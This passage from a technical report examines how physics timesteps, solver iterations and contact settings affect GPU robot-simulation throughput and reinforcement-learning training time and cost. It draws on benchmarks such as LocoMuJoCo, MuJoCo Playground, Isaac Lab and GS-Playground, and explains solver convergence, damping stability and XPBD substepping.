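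Isaac Gym's robot-hand tasks show how much the number of physics steps per action can affect the number of control steps per second. Makoviychuk and colleagues' setup table lists two versions of a task for the Shadow Hand, a robot hand with about as many joints as a human hand. Both use a timestep of 1/120 s, but one takes two physics steps per action and the other takes six. If the physics ran equally fast in both and nothing else took time, the first version would complete three times as many control steps per second.

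Even the published settings can be ambiguous. For a simulated helicopter, the same table gives a timestep of 1/200 s and a control step of 1/100 s, or two physics steps per action. The conference version by Makoviychuk and colleagues gives 1/200 s for both, or one physics step per action.

### Measurements on the Unitree G1

*LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most carefully documented recent measurements. It presents a library for training simulated humanoids and four-legged robots, and compares the library with mjlab and MuJoCo Playground on one humanoid, the Unitree G1, and one GPU, an RTX 4090.

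Speed depends on the task as well as the framework, so mjlab's walking task and Playground's joystick task were rebuilt inside LocoMuJoCo. When recorded steps from the original tasks were replayed in the copies with the same physics results, the observations, rewards and terminations matched to within rounding error.

They organised the measurements into four blocks:

- Block A uses mjlab's task with full self-collision, which means that any two parts of the robot may touch unless the model excludes the pair.
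- Block B uses the same task but keeps only the contacts between the feet and the floor.
- Block C uses Playground's task, which has five listed contact pairs.
- Block D uses an older LocoMuJoCo task with settings tuned for MJX and eight contacts between feet and floor.

Blocks A to C use a 5 ms timestep and four physics steps per control step. The test set all actions to zero for 50 warm-up and 200 timed control steps. Each result is the mean of ten measurements, five from each of two passes that went through the settings in opposite orders. With 1,024 or more environments, the two passes agreed to within 2.3%.

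The table gives control steps per second at three environment counts. "Limits" are the maximum numbers of solver and line-search iterations, and "MJX" is the JAX version.

| Block | Limits | Framework and engine | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 20 | mjlab, MuJoCo Warp | 135,764 | 314,703 | 393,183 |
| A | 10 and 20 | LocoMuJoCo, MuJoCo Warp | 185,070 | 338,543 | 377,642 |
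| A | 10 and 20 | LocoMuJoCo, MJX | 10,649 | 7,870 | 7,574 |
| B | 10 and 20 | mjlab, MuJoCo Warp | 138,262 | 322,327 | 403,180 |
| B | 10 and 20 | LocoMuJoCo, MuJoCo Warp | 190,612 | 352,790 | 394,745 |
| B | 10 and 20 | LocoMuJoCo, MJX | 52,684 | 68,343 | 71,557 |
| C | 3 and 5 | Playground, MuJoCo Warp | 307,697 | 582,519 | 654,222 |
| C | 3 and 5 | LocoMuJoCo, MuJoCo Warp | 323,233 | 644,162 | 727,907 |
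| C | 3 and 5 | Playground, MJX | 128,130 | 198,491 | 217,588 |
| C | 3 and 5 | LocoMuJoCo, MJX | 130,834 | 201,070 | 220,322 |
| D | 2 and 4 | LocoMuJoCo, MuJoCo Warp | 427,123 | 786,875 | 831,463 |
| D | 2 and 4 | LocoMuJoCo, MJX | 232,238 | 341,540 | 325,174 |

At 8,192 environments, mjlab's own task runs at about 393,000 control steps per second and Playground's at about 654,000, both on MuJoCo Warp. The 66% difference reflects more than Playground's lower iteration limits. Playground's task also has fewer contacts, different observations and rewards, and less reserved space (16 contacts and 128 constraints per environment, compared with 48 and 300), and it adds sensor noise and random pushes, which take some time. Al-Hafez and colleagues therefore warn readers to compare numbers only within a block.

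Other rows of the table show that the limits alone can't explain the gap. Within LocoMuJoCo, moving from block A to block C at 8,192 environments makes MuJoCo Warp 1.9 times as fast and MJX 29 times as fast. Moving from block B to block C, where both tasks have few contacts, makes MJX only 3.1 times as fast. The iteration limits fall by the same amount in all three comparisons. On MuJoCo Warp, the solver may also stop well before ten iterations when the robot holds its pose, so the lower limit may save little time. Timing Playground's task again with limits of 10 and 20, and no other change, would isolate the effect of the limits.

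The warning doesn't apply to blocks A and B, because they differ only in their contacts. With full self-collision, MJX checks 502 pairs of shapes at every physics step. The feet-only version cuts this to 14 and makes MJX 4.9 to 9.4 times as fast. An MJX user with a crowded collision model can therefore gain far more speed by removing contacts than they would lose by halving the timestep. MuJoCo Warp, which discards distant pairs with a quick first test, changes speed by less than 5%, so removing contacts from this robot frees almost no time for finer settings.

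The results also support testing at several environment counts. In block A, LocoMuJoCo is 36% faster than mjlab at 1,024 environments and 4% slower at 8,192, although both use MuJoCo Warp. Dividing the environment count by the throughput gives the time for one control step of the whole batch. For mjlab, this time is about 4.7 ms with a single environment, 7.5 ms with 1,024, 13 ms with 4,096 and 21 ms with 8,192. Going from 1 environment to 1,024 increases the time by 60%. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 also increases it by 60%, so throughput rises by 25%. Adding environments can therefore recover much of the throughput lost to a finer setting at 1,024 environments, but much less at 8,192.

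With full self-collision, MJX's throughput falls from 10,649 to 7,574 control steps per second as the environment count rises from 1,024 to 8,192. With 8,192 environments, it needs 16.6 GiB of GPU memory, whereas mjlab needs 1.8 GiB.

Settings unrelated to the solver can affect speed as much as a moderate change in the number of iterations. For the comparison, Al-Hafez and colleagues turned off mjlab's random variation of the physics and used a simpler integrator than mjlab's default. Restoring both settings lowers mjlab's throughput at 8,192 environments by 20%, from 393,000 to 313,000 control steps per second. Someone who changed the integrator along with the timestep in a sweep could easily attribute part of such a loss to the timestep.

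Block D has the highest numbers in the table, but its control frequency is 100 Hz instead of 50, so each control step covers half as much simulated time. On MuJoCo Warp with 8,192 environments, block D's 831,463 control steps per second equal about 8,300 simulated seconds per real second. LocoMuJoCo's 727,907 control steps per second in block C equal about 14,600.

### Nearest substitutes for an isolated sweep

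Other published tests also leave the effect of a single setting uncertain. The *Kamino* paper raises the iteration count of XPBD, another solver in the Newton engine, from its default of 2 to 20, and to 200 in two tests. It notes that more iterations directly affect XPBD's speed but gives no timings for the different counts. On a two-legged robot, MuJoCo Warp reached 6.1 million physics steps per second, XPBD 580,000 and Kamino 240,000, but the solvers can't always use the same timestep. On an animated figure with 13 closed loops in its mechanism, the other two needed a timestep of 0.2 ms, while Kamino remained stable at 5 ms and so covered the same simulated time in one twenty-fifth as many steps.

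Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, notes that a MuJoCo Playground task in which a robot hand turns an object trains about six times slower than one in which a two-finger gripper pushes an object, on the same hardware. Playground tunes the timestep, iteration limits and contact limits separately for each task. The factor of six therefore reflects both a harder scene and different settings, and the published figures don't separate their effects.

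### Why headline figures do not compare

Abuelsamen's survey covers 113 methods for controlling robot hands and lists five facts needed to interpret a throughput figure: the number of environments, the GPU, the physics and control timesteps, the solver iteration budget, and whether the timing includes rendering and policy updates. He finds that almost nobody reports all five. Of 47 papers that name a GPU-parallel simulator, 19 give no environment count. No paper introducing an engine gives a default physics timestep, and an iteration count is given for only four engines. The Isaac Lab paper gives no timestep, decimation or iteration count for any task.

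He also compares four well-known figures and finds that they measure four different quantities:

| Framework | Published figure | What the timing includes | GPUs | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 150,000 environment steps per second | Physics, observations and rewards | One A100 | 16,384 |
| Isaac Lab | Over 900,000 frames per second | The whole training loop | Eight RTX Pro 6000 | 16,384 |
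| ManiSkill3 | Over 30,000 frames per second | Physics and camera images, without rewards | One RTX 4090 | Not stated |
| Orbit | 125,000 frames per second | Physics only | RTX 3090 | Not stated |

Isaac Lab's total throughput is six times Isaac Gym's, but its throughput per GPU is lower, at about 112,500 compared with 150,000. This doesn't mean Isaac Lab is slower, because its figure includes policy updates and comes from a different task on different GPUs. Policy updates can have a large or small effect on throughput. In *CRESSim-Neo*, training throughput stayed close to pure stepping throughput for most of the heavier tasks, where simulation took most of the time.

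Isaac Gym also reports peaks of 700,000 environment steps per second for Ant, a simple four-legged robot, and 200,000 for a humanoid. Ant averaged 540,000 in a training run with 4,096 environments. Both tasks use two physics steps per control step, so the peaks correspond to 1.4 million and 400,000 physics steps per second. The tasks also have the same timestep and control frequency, so the 3.5-fold difference in throughput reflects the difference between the scenes, provided that the solver settings were the same too.

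Simulators timed at the same timestep can still be hard to compare, because their solver iterations and environment counts may differ. Zhang and colleagues timed seven simulators with a 10 ms timestep on one RTX 5070, in two scenes: a robot arm moving at random, and a stack of 27 cubes falling to the ground. They counted physics steps and left out rendering, but they don't give the solver iteration counts. Their summary lists each simulator at the largest environment count it could run, which for the arm ranged from 32,768 to 524,288.

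The simulators ranked differently in the two scenes. Genesis was the fastest with the arm, at 11.1 million physics steps per second, six times Isaac Lab's 1.85 million. With the cubes, Isaac Lab reached 472,000 and Genesis only 22,000. Genesis ran about 500 times faster with the arm than with the cubes on the same GPU and at the same timestep, but it used 131,072 environments for the arm and 2,048 for the cubes. Abuelsamen found no throughput figure in Genesis's README to support the much larger speed claims that circulate about it.

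## Converting lost throughput into training time

Halving a simulator's speed rarely doubles policy training time, because simulation is only one part of training. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, repeatedly runs the current policy in the simulator to collect a batch of experience, then pauses the simulator while it updates the policy's neural network on that batch. Smaller timesteps and extra solver iterations lengthen only the collection phase.

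### The training-time formula

Let p be the share of training time spent on physics, and let m be the factor by which a finer setting multiplies the cost of the physics. If training used to take one unit of time, the physics now takes pm and everything else still takes 1 − p. The new training time is the sum of the two:

1 + p(m − 1)

Suppose the physics takes twice as long to compute, so m = 2. If physics took 10% of the original training time, training now takes 1.1 times as long, which adds 6 minutes to a one-hour run. If it took 80%, training takes 1.8 times as long, which adds 48 minutes.

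The share p grows as the physics becomes finer. If p starts at 10%, doubling the physics time raises it to 0.2/1.1, or 18%, so a second doubling adds 18% to the training time rather than another 10%. The simplest approach is to keep the original p and measure m from the original setting. Training time is then 1.3 times the original when the physics takes four times as long, and 1.7 times when it takes eight times as long.

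The slowdown m and the share of training time it applies to must cover the same work. In the invented example used to estimate costs, halving the timestep doubled the physics work but made the whole simulation only 1.91 times slower. An m of 1.91 from a throughput sweep must therefore be paired with the share of training time spent on the whole simulation, and an m of 2 with the share spent on physics steps alone.

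Dividing training throughput by simulation throughput gives the share of training time spent on the whole simulation. If the simulator alone runs 100,000 control steps per second and training runs 20,000, simulation takes about 20% of training time. This works only when data collection and policy updates alternate, and when both measurements use the same settings and number of environments.

### Measured shares

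In the MuJoCo Playground paper, Zakka and colleagues timed PPO training from camera images on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole) and picking up a small block with a Franka robot arm. The table gives the time per control step on one RTX 4090, averaged over five runs, with the share of training time in brackets.

| Component | Cartpole | Franka arm |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.7 µs (2%) | 15.6 µs (24%) |
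| Rendering | 1.8 µs (6%) | 11.5 µs (18%) |
| Policy inference | 0.4 µs (1%) | 0.6 µs (1%) |
| Policy update | 29.1 µs (91%) | 36.2 µs (57%) |

Physics, rendering and inference together take 9% of training time for Cartpole and 43% for the arm. Doubling the physics time alone would lengthen training by about 2% for Cartpole and 24% for the arm. The arm's physics takes over 20 times as long per control step as Cartpole's, partly because the arm's policy acts only 20 times a second, so each action covers ten physics steps at a 5 ms timestep.

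Abuelsamen's conclusion from this breakdown, that physics takes a few percent of training time, is true of Cartpole but not of the arm. Both tasks also need convolutional networks to process images, which makes their policy updates unusually slow. Physics takes a larger share when the policy's inputs are joint angles, because the network can be much smaller.

An estimate for a walking humanoid supports this. Zakka and colleagues list 400 million control steps for training the Unitree G1 to walk, and report that training on flat ground took under 30 minutes on two RTX 4090s. In the speed tests described earlier, one RTX 4090 simulated about 218,000 control steps per second on Playground's G1 task with the JAX version of MJX. At that speed, two cards would need about 15 minutes for the simulation alone, or at least half of the training time. The estimate is rough because the software versions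 and environment counts differed between the training run and the speed tests.

The learning method matters as much as the network. *BlinkMimic*, Chen's system for teaching a humanoid to imitate recorded motions, trains a neural network to predict how the robot moves. It improves the policy mostly inside that learned model and uses the physics engine only to supply fresh data. Collection and updates together take 122 ms per iteration. The collection step described earlier accounts for 31 ms of that, including 11 ms of physics kernels.

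Chen did not test finer physics, but these figures allow an estimate. If the kernels took twice as long and nothing else changed, an iteration would take 9% longer. A smaller timestep would also add kernel launches and the gaps between them. If the whole collection phase took twice as long, the increase would be 25%. The full training run lasts 3.4 minutes, so doubling the physics work would add between 18 and 51 seconds. The upper figure is probably too high for the final version, because recording the collection step as a CUDA graph removed some of the gaps.

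Simulation takes up most of the training time in the surgical tasks of *CRESSim-Neo*, which include lifting soft tissue and suctioning blood. If p covers the whole simulation, it is close to 1 for most of these tasks. Some of the simulation time goes to rendering and simulated ultrasound, which finer physics would not slow. But for a task limited mainly by physics, doubling the physics time would nearly double the training time.

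Adding environments would not help much either. In a task where a robot pushes a soft body, throughput stopped growing at around 512 environments and reached only 8,860 control steps per second, compared with 2.03 million for Cartpole in the same simulator.

### When simulation and learning overlap

The formula assumes that the simulator waits during policy updates. Some systems run the simulation and the policy updates at the same time, so an iteration takes as long as the slower of the two. *Fast Muscle-Driven Whole-Body Motion Tracking with a Differentiable World Model* (He, Bakowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to train simulated human bodies with hundreds of muscles.

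With invented times of 30 ms for collection and 90 ms for updates, the difference looks like this:

| Collection time | Alternating | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 120 ms | 90 ms |
| 60 ms | 150 ms | 90 ms |
| 120 ms | 210 ms | 120 ms |

Doubling the collection time adds 25% to training time when collection and updates alternate. It adds nothing when they overlap, because an overlapping system slows down only once collection takes longer than the updates.

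This calculation is too optimistic if both phases compete for one GPU. *UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran the physics on a CPU and the updates on a GPU, and the CPU finished collecting before each update ended. When the same software used MuJoCo Warp, so that physics and updates shared the GPU, each cycle took longer. A separate processor can use its spare time for finer physics without lengthening the cycle, but on a shared GPU the extra physics takes computing power from the updates.

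The choice of algorithm also limits how much simulation and policy updates can overlap. PPO needs experience from the current policy, so very little of its simulation can run during an update, and training time for ordinary PPO is best estimated as the sum of the two phases. APPO, an asynchronous variant, corrects for slightly outdated experience and can collect the next batch during an update. Methods such as SAC (soft actor-critic) store experience and reuse it many times, so their simulation is even less tied to the updates.

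### Time to a given result

The formula compares runs with the same number of control steps, but the physics settings can change how many steps the policy needs. Coarse physics may make contacts jitter or feet slip, so that the task becomes harder to learn. It may also make the task easier in ways that would not work on a real robot. The quantity to compare is therefore the time to reach a given result:

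training time = time per control step × control steps needed

Finer physics multiplies the time per control step by 1 + p(m − 1), where p is the fraction of the original step time spent on physics and m is the factor by which physics time increases. Training finishes sooner only if the number of control steps falls by more than enough to offset this. If physics time doubles, the break-even reduction is 9% when p = 0.1 and 44% when p = 0.8. An improvement in learning speed that easily justifies finer physics for an image-based policy could therefore be far too small for a task dominated by simulation.

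Chen measured a similar trade-off with a different setting, the number of situations the policy practises in the learned model at each iteration. Doubling this number from 2,048 to 4,096 cut the number of iterations by 20%, but in an earlier version of the system it made each iteration 41% longer. Together, these figures imply that training would take about 13% longer.

The training target needs a strict definition because a policy can reach it once and then get worse. Chen's target is an average score of at least 0.82 out of 1 with no failures in 160 test runs, at three consecutive checkpoints. A comparison of physics settings should also use the same finely simulated test for every checkpoint. Otherwise, a policy trained with coarse physics might score well only because of errors in its own simulator.

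Small effects are hard to detect by comparing training runs. Three runs of *BlinkMimic* that differed only in their random seeds needed 1,169, 1,292 and 1,456 iterations to first reach a score of 0.82. Chen estimates that three seeds are too few to detect differences below about 15% under the stricter target, and doubling the physics kernels might add only 9%. Measuring the time per control step directly is better and takes a few minutes. Repeated training runs should be used only to find out whether the number of steps changes.

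### One or four physics steps per action

In *GS-Playground*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how coarser physics affects both training time and final reward. They trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, to follow velocity commands on flat ground and on stairs. Each run used either one or four physics steps per control step (a decimation of 1 or 4). They compared Isaac Lab with their own simulator on the same computer, which had an RTX 5070 Ti, for the same total number of training steps.

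| Simulator | Decimation | Flat ground | Stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Lab | 1 | 2.1 min | 11.0 min |
| Isaac Lab | 4 | 5.0 min | 31.8 min |
| GS-Playground | 1 | 3.9 min | 8.7 min |
| GS-Playground | 4 | 11.4 min | 22.6 min |

These times are labels on the paper's reward curves. This report matches them to the curves in legend order, which agrees with the paper's description of which runs were faster.

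On flat ground, Isaac Lab was fastest with a decimation of 1, but the policy did not reach a competitive reward. GS-Playground with a decimation of 1 ended with a reward comparable to Isaac Lab's with a decimation of 4, and took 3.9 minutes instead of 5.0. On stairs, with both simulators at a decimation of 1, GS-Playground trained faster than Isaac Lab and reached a higher reward. The paper reports that GS-Playground was also faster than Isaac Lab with a decimation of 4, but does not claim that its reward on stairs was as high.

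On flat ground, the coarse run finished 2.9 minutes sooner but did not produce the fine run's result, so an Isaac Lab user would not really save that time. Comparing throughput, or the time for a fixed number of steps, would have favoured the wrong setting.

Isaac Lab's training took 2.4 times as long on flat ground and 2.9 times as long on stairs with four physics steps per action as with one. If every physics step took the same time, physics accounted for about 46% of training time on flat ground and 63% on stairs with one step per action, and for about 77% and 87% with four. These shares are much higher than those for Playground's image-based tasks. Halving the timestep again, to eight physics steps per action, would lengthen the flat-ground run from 5.0 to about 8.9 minutes and the stairs run from 31.8 to about 60. A decimation of 2, which the experiment did not test, would take about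 3.1 minutes on flat ground, but whether it would also reach the full reward is unknown.

The interpretation depends on whether the timestep changed. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses Isaac Lab with a 5 ms timestep and a decimation of 4 for the similar Unitree Go2, which gives 50 control steps per second. Keeping that frequency with a decimation of 1 requires a 20 ms timestep. Jia, Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to a solver that tolerates larger timesteps, which suggests that they lengthened the timestep in this way, but they don't list the timestep for each run.

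If the timestep had stayed at 5 ms, the control frequency would have risen to 200 Hz. The same number of control steps would have covered a quarter as much simulated time, which could partly explain Isaac Lab's low reward.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues also built MotrixSim, the engine that performed better in the comparison, so they had reason to tune it well and to know it better than Isaac Lab. Their test of a robot arm gripping and shaking an object, at timesteps of 2 and 10 ms, gives mixed support for the claim about large timesteps. The CPU version of MotrixSim held the object in all 90 trials at both timesteps, but the GPU version dropped from 90 successes to 74 at the larger one. Isaac Sim succeeded in 60 of 90 trials at both, so the larger timestep did it no visible harm. Neither timestep was as large as 20 ms. The walking experiment is good evidence that a coarse timestep can spoil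 training in Isaac Lab, but weaker evidence about which engine is better.

### GPU-hours and money

One training run rarely settles anything. As Zakka and colleagues point out, designing a reward is an iterative process, because a policy often earns the reward by behaving in unexpected ways. The user has to adjust the reward and train again. Repeated runs with different seeds then show whether the result was luck. The total bill is

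runs × GPUs per run × hours per run × price per GPU-hour

Suppose a project needs ten runs for tuning and five more for the final seeds. The table shows how many GPU-hours these 15 runs take, and how many more they would take if the physics for each control step took twice as long to compute and the number of control steps stayed the same.

| Training run | Time per run | Physics share | GPU-hours for 15 runs | Extra GPU-hours |
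|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BlinkMimic*, RTX 4090 | 3.4 min | 9–25% | 0.85 | 0.08–0.21 |
| Isaac Lab, Go1 on stairs, RTX 5070 Ti | 31.8 min | 87% | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| MuscleMimic, H100 | 68 h | 10%, assumed | 1,026 | 103 |
| MuscleMimic, H100 | 68 h | 80%, assumed | 1,026 | 821 |

MuscleMimic trains a simulated human body with 354 muscles to imitate recorded movements. According to He and colleagues, its PPO training took 3.2 billion control steps at about 13,000 per second, which comes to 68 hours on one H100. They don't report what share of that time went to physics, so the table uses the two shares from the worked example.

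The extra cost is the last column multiplied by the GPU's hourly rental price. At $1 per GPU-hour, doubling the physics adds about $7 to the Go1 project, between $103 and $821 to the muscle project, and at most about 21 cents to *BlinkMimic*. Hourly prices differ between these GPUs, so each row needs its own price.

Elapsed time can matter more than cost. On a single H100, the 15 muscle runs would take 43 days, or 77 days with the finer physics if p = 0.8. Running them in parallel on 15 H100s would use the same number of GPU-hours but take 2.9 days, or 5.1 days with the finer physics.

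Splitting one run across several GPUs is less efficient than using one. Zakka and colleagues trained a robot hand to turn a cube in about 2,080 seconds on one RTX 4090 and about 670 seconds on eight H100s, which are data-centre cards, with 8,192 environments and the same training settings in both runs. The eight H100s were about three times as fast but used 1.49 GPU-hours instead of 0.58. Someone who adds GPUs to make up for slower physics may therefore recover the lost time but use more GPU-hours, both because of the extra physics and because each GPU is used less efficiently.

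Short runs on rented machines also include a fixed startup time that the physics settings barely affect. He and colleagues spent about 9 minutes compiling code and recording CUDA graphs on a fresh machine before a training run that reached its target in 6.3 minutes. Saving the compiled code and reloading it would reduce the rental cost of such a run by more than coarser physics could.

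## Choosing between smaller timesteps and more solver iterations

Smaller timesteps and extra solver iterations both slow the simulation, but they correct different errors. If a fast fingertip passes through a thin plate, more iterations will not help, because the solver can only act on contacts that collision detection has found.

| Error | Smaller timestep | More iterations | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
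| Bodies overlap or pass through each other between collision searches | Reduces it in proportion | No effect | Thicker shapes, earlier contact detection |
| Contact forces are wrong because the solver stopped early | Usually reduces it | Reduces it, slowly at large mass ratios | A different solver |
| Bodies overlap because the contact is soft | No effect at fixed stiffness | No effect | Stiffer contacts |
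| Sliding bodies hover in MuJoCo's contact model | Reduces it in proportion | No effect | A different contact model |
| Explicit joint damping makes the robot shake or explode | Removes it below a limit | No effect | Implicit damping |
| Overlapping bodies fly apart | Can make it worse | Can prevent the overlap | A lower depenetration velocity |

### Motion between collision searches

A body moving at 1 m/s travels 5 mm in a 5 ms timestep and 1 mm in a 1 ms timestep. If the engine detects contact only after bodies touch, a foot landing at that speed can sink up to 5 mm into the floor in a 5 ms timestep before any contact force acts on it.

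The collision search can miss a thin object entirely if the distance travelled in one timestep exceeds the combined thickness of the two bodies along the direction of motion. A 10 mm fingertip and a 3 mm plate have a combined thickness of 13 mm, so with a 5 ms timestep the fingertip can pass through the plate undetected at speeds above 2.6 m/s. At lower speeds, the search may detect the fingertip only after most of it has passed through, and the solver may then push it out on the far side.

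Many engines also create contacts between bodies that are close but not yet touching, so the solver can slow them before they overlap. If the detection margin is larger than the distance the bodies travel in one step, a user can often keep a longer timestep.

### Forces from an unfinished solve

Large mass ratios make Gauss-Seidel solvers, which correct one contact at a time, converge very slowly. A simple case shows why. A light block of mass m rests on the floor and carries a heavy block of mass M. The solver has to find the force f₁ between the floor and the light block, and the force f₂ between the two blocks. Each pass makes two corrections:

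1. It sets f₁ so that the light block stays still, given the current f₂. This gives f₁ = f₂ + mg.
2. It sets f₂ so that the blocks don't approach each other, given the new f₁. This gives f₂ = f₁ × M/(M + m).

Each pass therefore multiplies the remaining error by M/(M + m). With equal masses, the error halves every pass. If the upper block is ten times heavier, the error falls by only 9% per pass, and a solver that starts from zero force supports only 32% of the upper block's weight after four passes. Cutting the error tenfold takes about 24 passes at a mass ratio of 10, about 230 at a ratio of 100 and about 2.3 million at a ratio of a million. If the lighter block is on top, the solver converges almost immediately.

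Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, tested solvers on a 1,000 kg cube stacked on a 1 g cube. The solvers that work contact by contact failed to converge within the 10,000-iteration limit. A Newton solver and two other methods that treat all the contacts together performed well. The contact-by-contact solvers became more accurate as the two masses got closer.

Real robots have smaller mass ratios, but their contacts also affect one another through the joints. In *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation*, Carpentier, Le Lidec and Montaut (2024) simulated the humanoid Talos falling to the ground, with a mass ratio of only 10. Gauss-Seidel cycled without converging. It also failed to reach the required accuracy within 20,000 iterations on two sets of difficult benchmark problems with up to 200 contacts each. The paper presents a competing solver, and its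 tests require more accuracy than a training run may need.

Moderate accuracy is often enough for walking. Le Lidec and colleagues ran the same controller for a small four-legged robot with several contact solvers. On flat ground with good grip, the choice of solver hardly affected the robot's speed. On bumpy, slippery ground, the speeds soon differed between solvers, partly because some contact models treat sliding differently and partly because Gauss-Seidel sometimes reached its iteration limit. The study used its own CPU versions of all the solvers, so its results apply more to the algorithms than to PhysX or MuJoCo themselves.

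A smaller timestep doesn't make a single pass more effective, because the factor M/(M + m) doesn't depend on the timestep. But it does mean that gravity adds less speed in each step, so the same relative error leaves a smaller error in the motion. If the solver also warm-starts, progress carries over from one step to the next. *GS-Playground* (Jia et al.) reports that warm starting typically cut its Gauss-Seidel solver from over 50 iterations to fewer than 10 for stable stacks.

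Some wrong-looking forces remain even after the solver converges. When a cube rests on four contact points, friction forces at opposite corners can jam, meaning that they pull against each other and cancel out, so infinitely many combinations of forces produce the same motion. More iterations do not remove jamming, because the jammed forces already satisfy every constraint. In tests by Le Lidec and colleagues, solvers that handled one contact at a time often returned jammed forces, while methods that handled all contacts together avoided them. Jamming did not affect the cube's motion, but a policy that observes contact forces, or earns reward based on them, could still learn from values that no real sensor would measure.

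### Overlap from soft contacts

A soft contact behaves like a spring, so a resting body sinks until the spring force balances its load. With a stiffness of 100,000 N/m, a foot carrying 200 N sinks 2 mm at any stable timestep and with any number of iterations, provided that the solver converges. Abuelsamen therefore describes penetration depth as a property of the chosen softness, not of the engine.

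MuJoCo's solver requires some softness in contacts. Le Lidec and colleagues regard this added softness as a numerical trick with no physical purpose, whereas MuJoCo's documentation presents soft contacts as a way to imitate real materials. To reduce the overlap between bodies in contact, the user has to change the contact parameters. A smaller timestep can make this possible, because MuJoCo by default keeps a contact's time constant, which sets how quickly the contact corrects errors, at two timesteps or more.

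MuJoCo's contact model also produces a small gap under sliding bodies. The gap is roughly

timestep × friction coefficient × sliding speed

A foot sliding at 1 m/s with a friction coefficient of 0.4 hovers about 2 mm above the floor at a 5 ms timestep and 0.4 mm at 1 ms. Le Lidec and colleagues confirmed that the error in the path of a cube dragged across a plane grew in proportion to the timestep. Extra solver iterations would only compute the same gap under the foot more precisely. Researchers still debate whether the gap matters for robotics.

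### Joint damping and the 4 ms limit

Joint damping slows a joint with a torque proportional to its speed. It can make a simulation explode even when the robot touches nothing, and the constraint solver may play no part in it. For a joint with inertia I, damping d and speed ω, the equation of motion is

I × (rate of change of ω) = −d × ω

*Explicit* integration computes the damping torque from the speed at the start of the step and applies it for the whole timestep h. The new speed is

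new ω = (1 − hd/I) × old ω

The speed dies away only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which requires

h < 2I/d

With I = 0.01 kg m² and d = 5 N m s/rad, the limit is 2 × 0.01/5 = 0.004 s, or 4 ms.

| Timestep | Explicit factor per step | Result | True factor | Implicit factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.5 | Slows smoothly | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 2 ms | 0 | Stops in one step | 0.37 | 0.50 |
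| 3 ms | −0.5 | Swings back and forth, but slows | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 ms | −1.5 | Reverses and speeds up | 0.08 | 0.29 |

With a 5 ms timestep, the torque is so large that it reverses the joint's rotation and leaves it turning faster than before. After ten steps, or 50 ms, the joint turns about 58 times as fast as it did at the start. With a 2 ms timestep, the simulation is stable, but the joint stops sooner than it should.

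*Implicit* integration computes the torque from the speed at the end of the step. That speed is still unknown, but the equation is easy to solve:

new ω = old ω / (1 + hd/I)

This factor is always between 0 and 1, so the damping can't make the joint diverge at any timestep. For a whole robot, the simulator adds h times the damping matrix to the inertia matrix before it solves for the accelerations, which takes little extra computation. The result is still inexact, and at a 5 ms timestep the joint keeps 29% of its speed instead of the correct 8%.

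The limit often applies to joint controllers in training code. In the walking-robot controller described earlier, the gain k₂ on joint speed acts as d, and Python code that computes the torque between physics steps makes the damping explicit. Isaac Gym's substeps do not help here, because the torque changes only once per dt, so dt itself has to stay below 2I/d. The user can lower dt and raise the decimation to match, or move the controller into the simulator's joint drive if that drive handles damping implicitly.

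The relevant inertia also includes that of the motor's rotor, which can add a lot through a gearbox. A robot model that leaves out the rotor's inertia has a stricter limit than the real joint has.

### Many small steps with one iteration each

For solvers that relax constraints one at a time, there is good evidence that smaller timesteps are a better use of computation than more iterations. *Small Steps in Physics Simulation* (Macklin, Storey and colleagues, 2019) compared one large step of n solver iterations with n small steps of one iteration each, so both versions made n passes over the constraints.

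The tests used extended position-based dynamics (XPBD), a method that moves bodies directly to positions that satisfy the constraints. Macklin, Müller and Chentanez designed it so that a material's stiffness doesn't depend on the timestep or the iteration count (*XPBD*). In the older version, stiffness depended on both, so changing the timestep would also have changed the stiffness.

The small-step method works as follows:

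1. Search for collisions once, using the motion predicted for the whole frame.
2. Divide the frame into n substeps.
3. In each substep, predict the new positions from the current speeds and forces.
4. Make one pass over the constraints to correct those positions.
5. Compute the new speeds from the change in position.

The advantage of small timesteps comes from how each body's position is predicted. In one step, a force moves a body by an amount proportional to the square of the timestep. Gravity adds about 2.7 mm to a body's predicted fall over 1/60 s, but only 0.27 micrometres over a hundredth of that time. With small timesteps, each solver pass therefore has a far smaller error to correct, and the next substep starts from corrected positions.

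In one test, a weight hung from a chain of rigid bodies, with a mass ratio of 1,000:

| Substeps | Iterations per substep | Time per frame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 ms | Joints visibly separate |
| 1 | 500 | 17 ms | Chain still stretches |
| 100 | 1 | 6 ms | Chain is stiff and stable |

With the same number of passes, small steps took 50% longer because they also repeated the integration. But the large-step version did worse even with nearly three times the small-step version's computing time. In another test, a stack of capsules with a heavy box on top collapsed with 100 iterations but stayed up with 100 substeps.

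In a more extreme test, a chain of 20 particles, about 20 cm long, carried a load that gave a mass ratio of 100,000. The position error at the bottom was 322.1 m with 100 iterations and 3.2 m with 100 substeps. Even the smaller error is about 16 times the length of the chain.

The equal-cost comparison doesn't carry over directly to a robot simulator, because halving the timestep usually repeats the collision search and everything else in the physics step. In the earlier invented cost example, eight physics steps with five iterations each (40 in total) take as long as four steps with 25 each (100 in total). Small steps may still work better, as they did with the hanging weight, but by less than the results at equal iteration counts suggest.

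Smaller steps also reduce some errors less than others. Macklin and colleagues note that velocity errors fall only in proportion to the timestep, not its square, so very strong damping may still need an accurate implicit solve. None of their tests involved a learned policy.

### Substeps inside PhysX's solver

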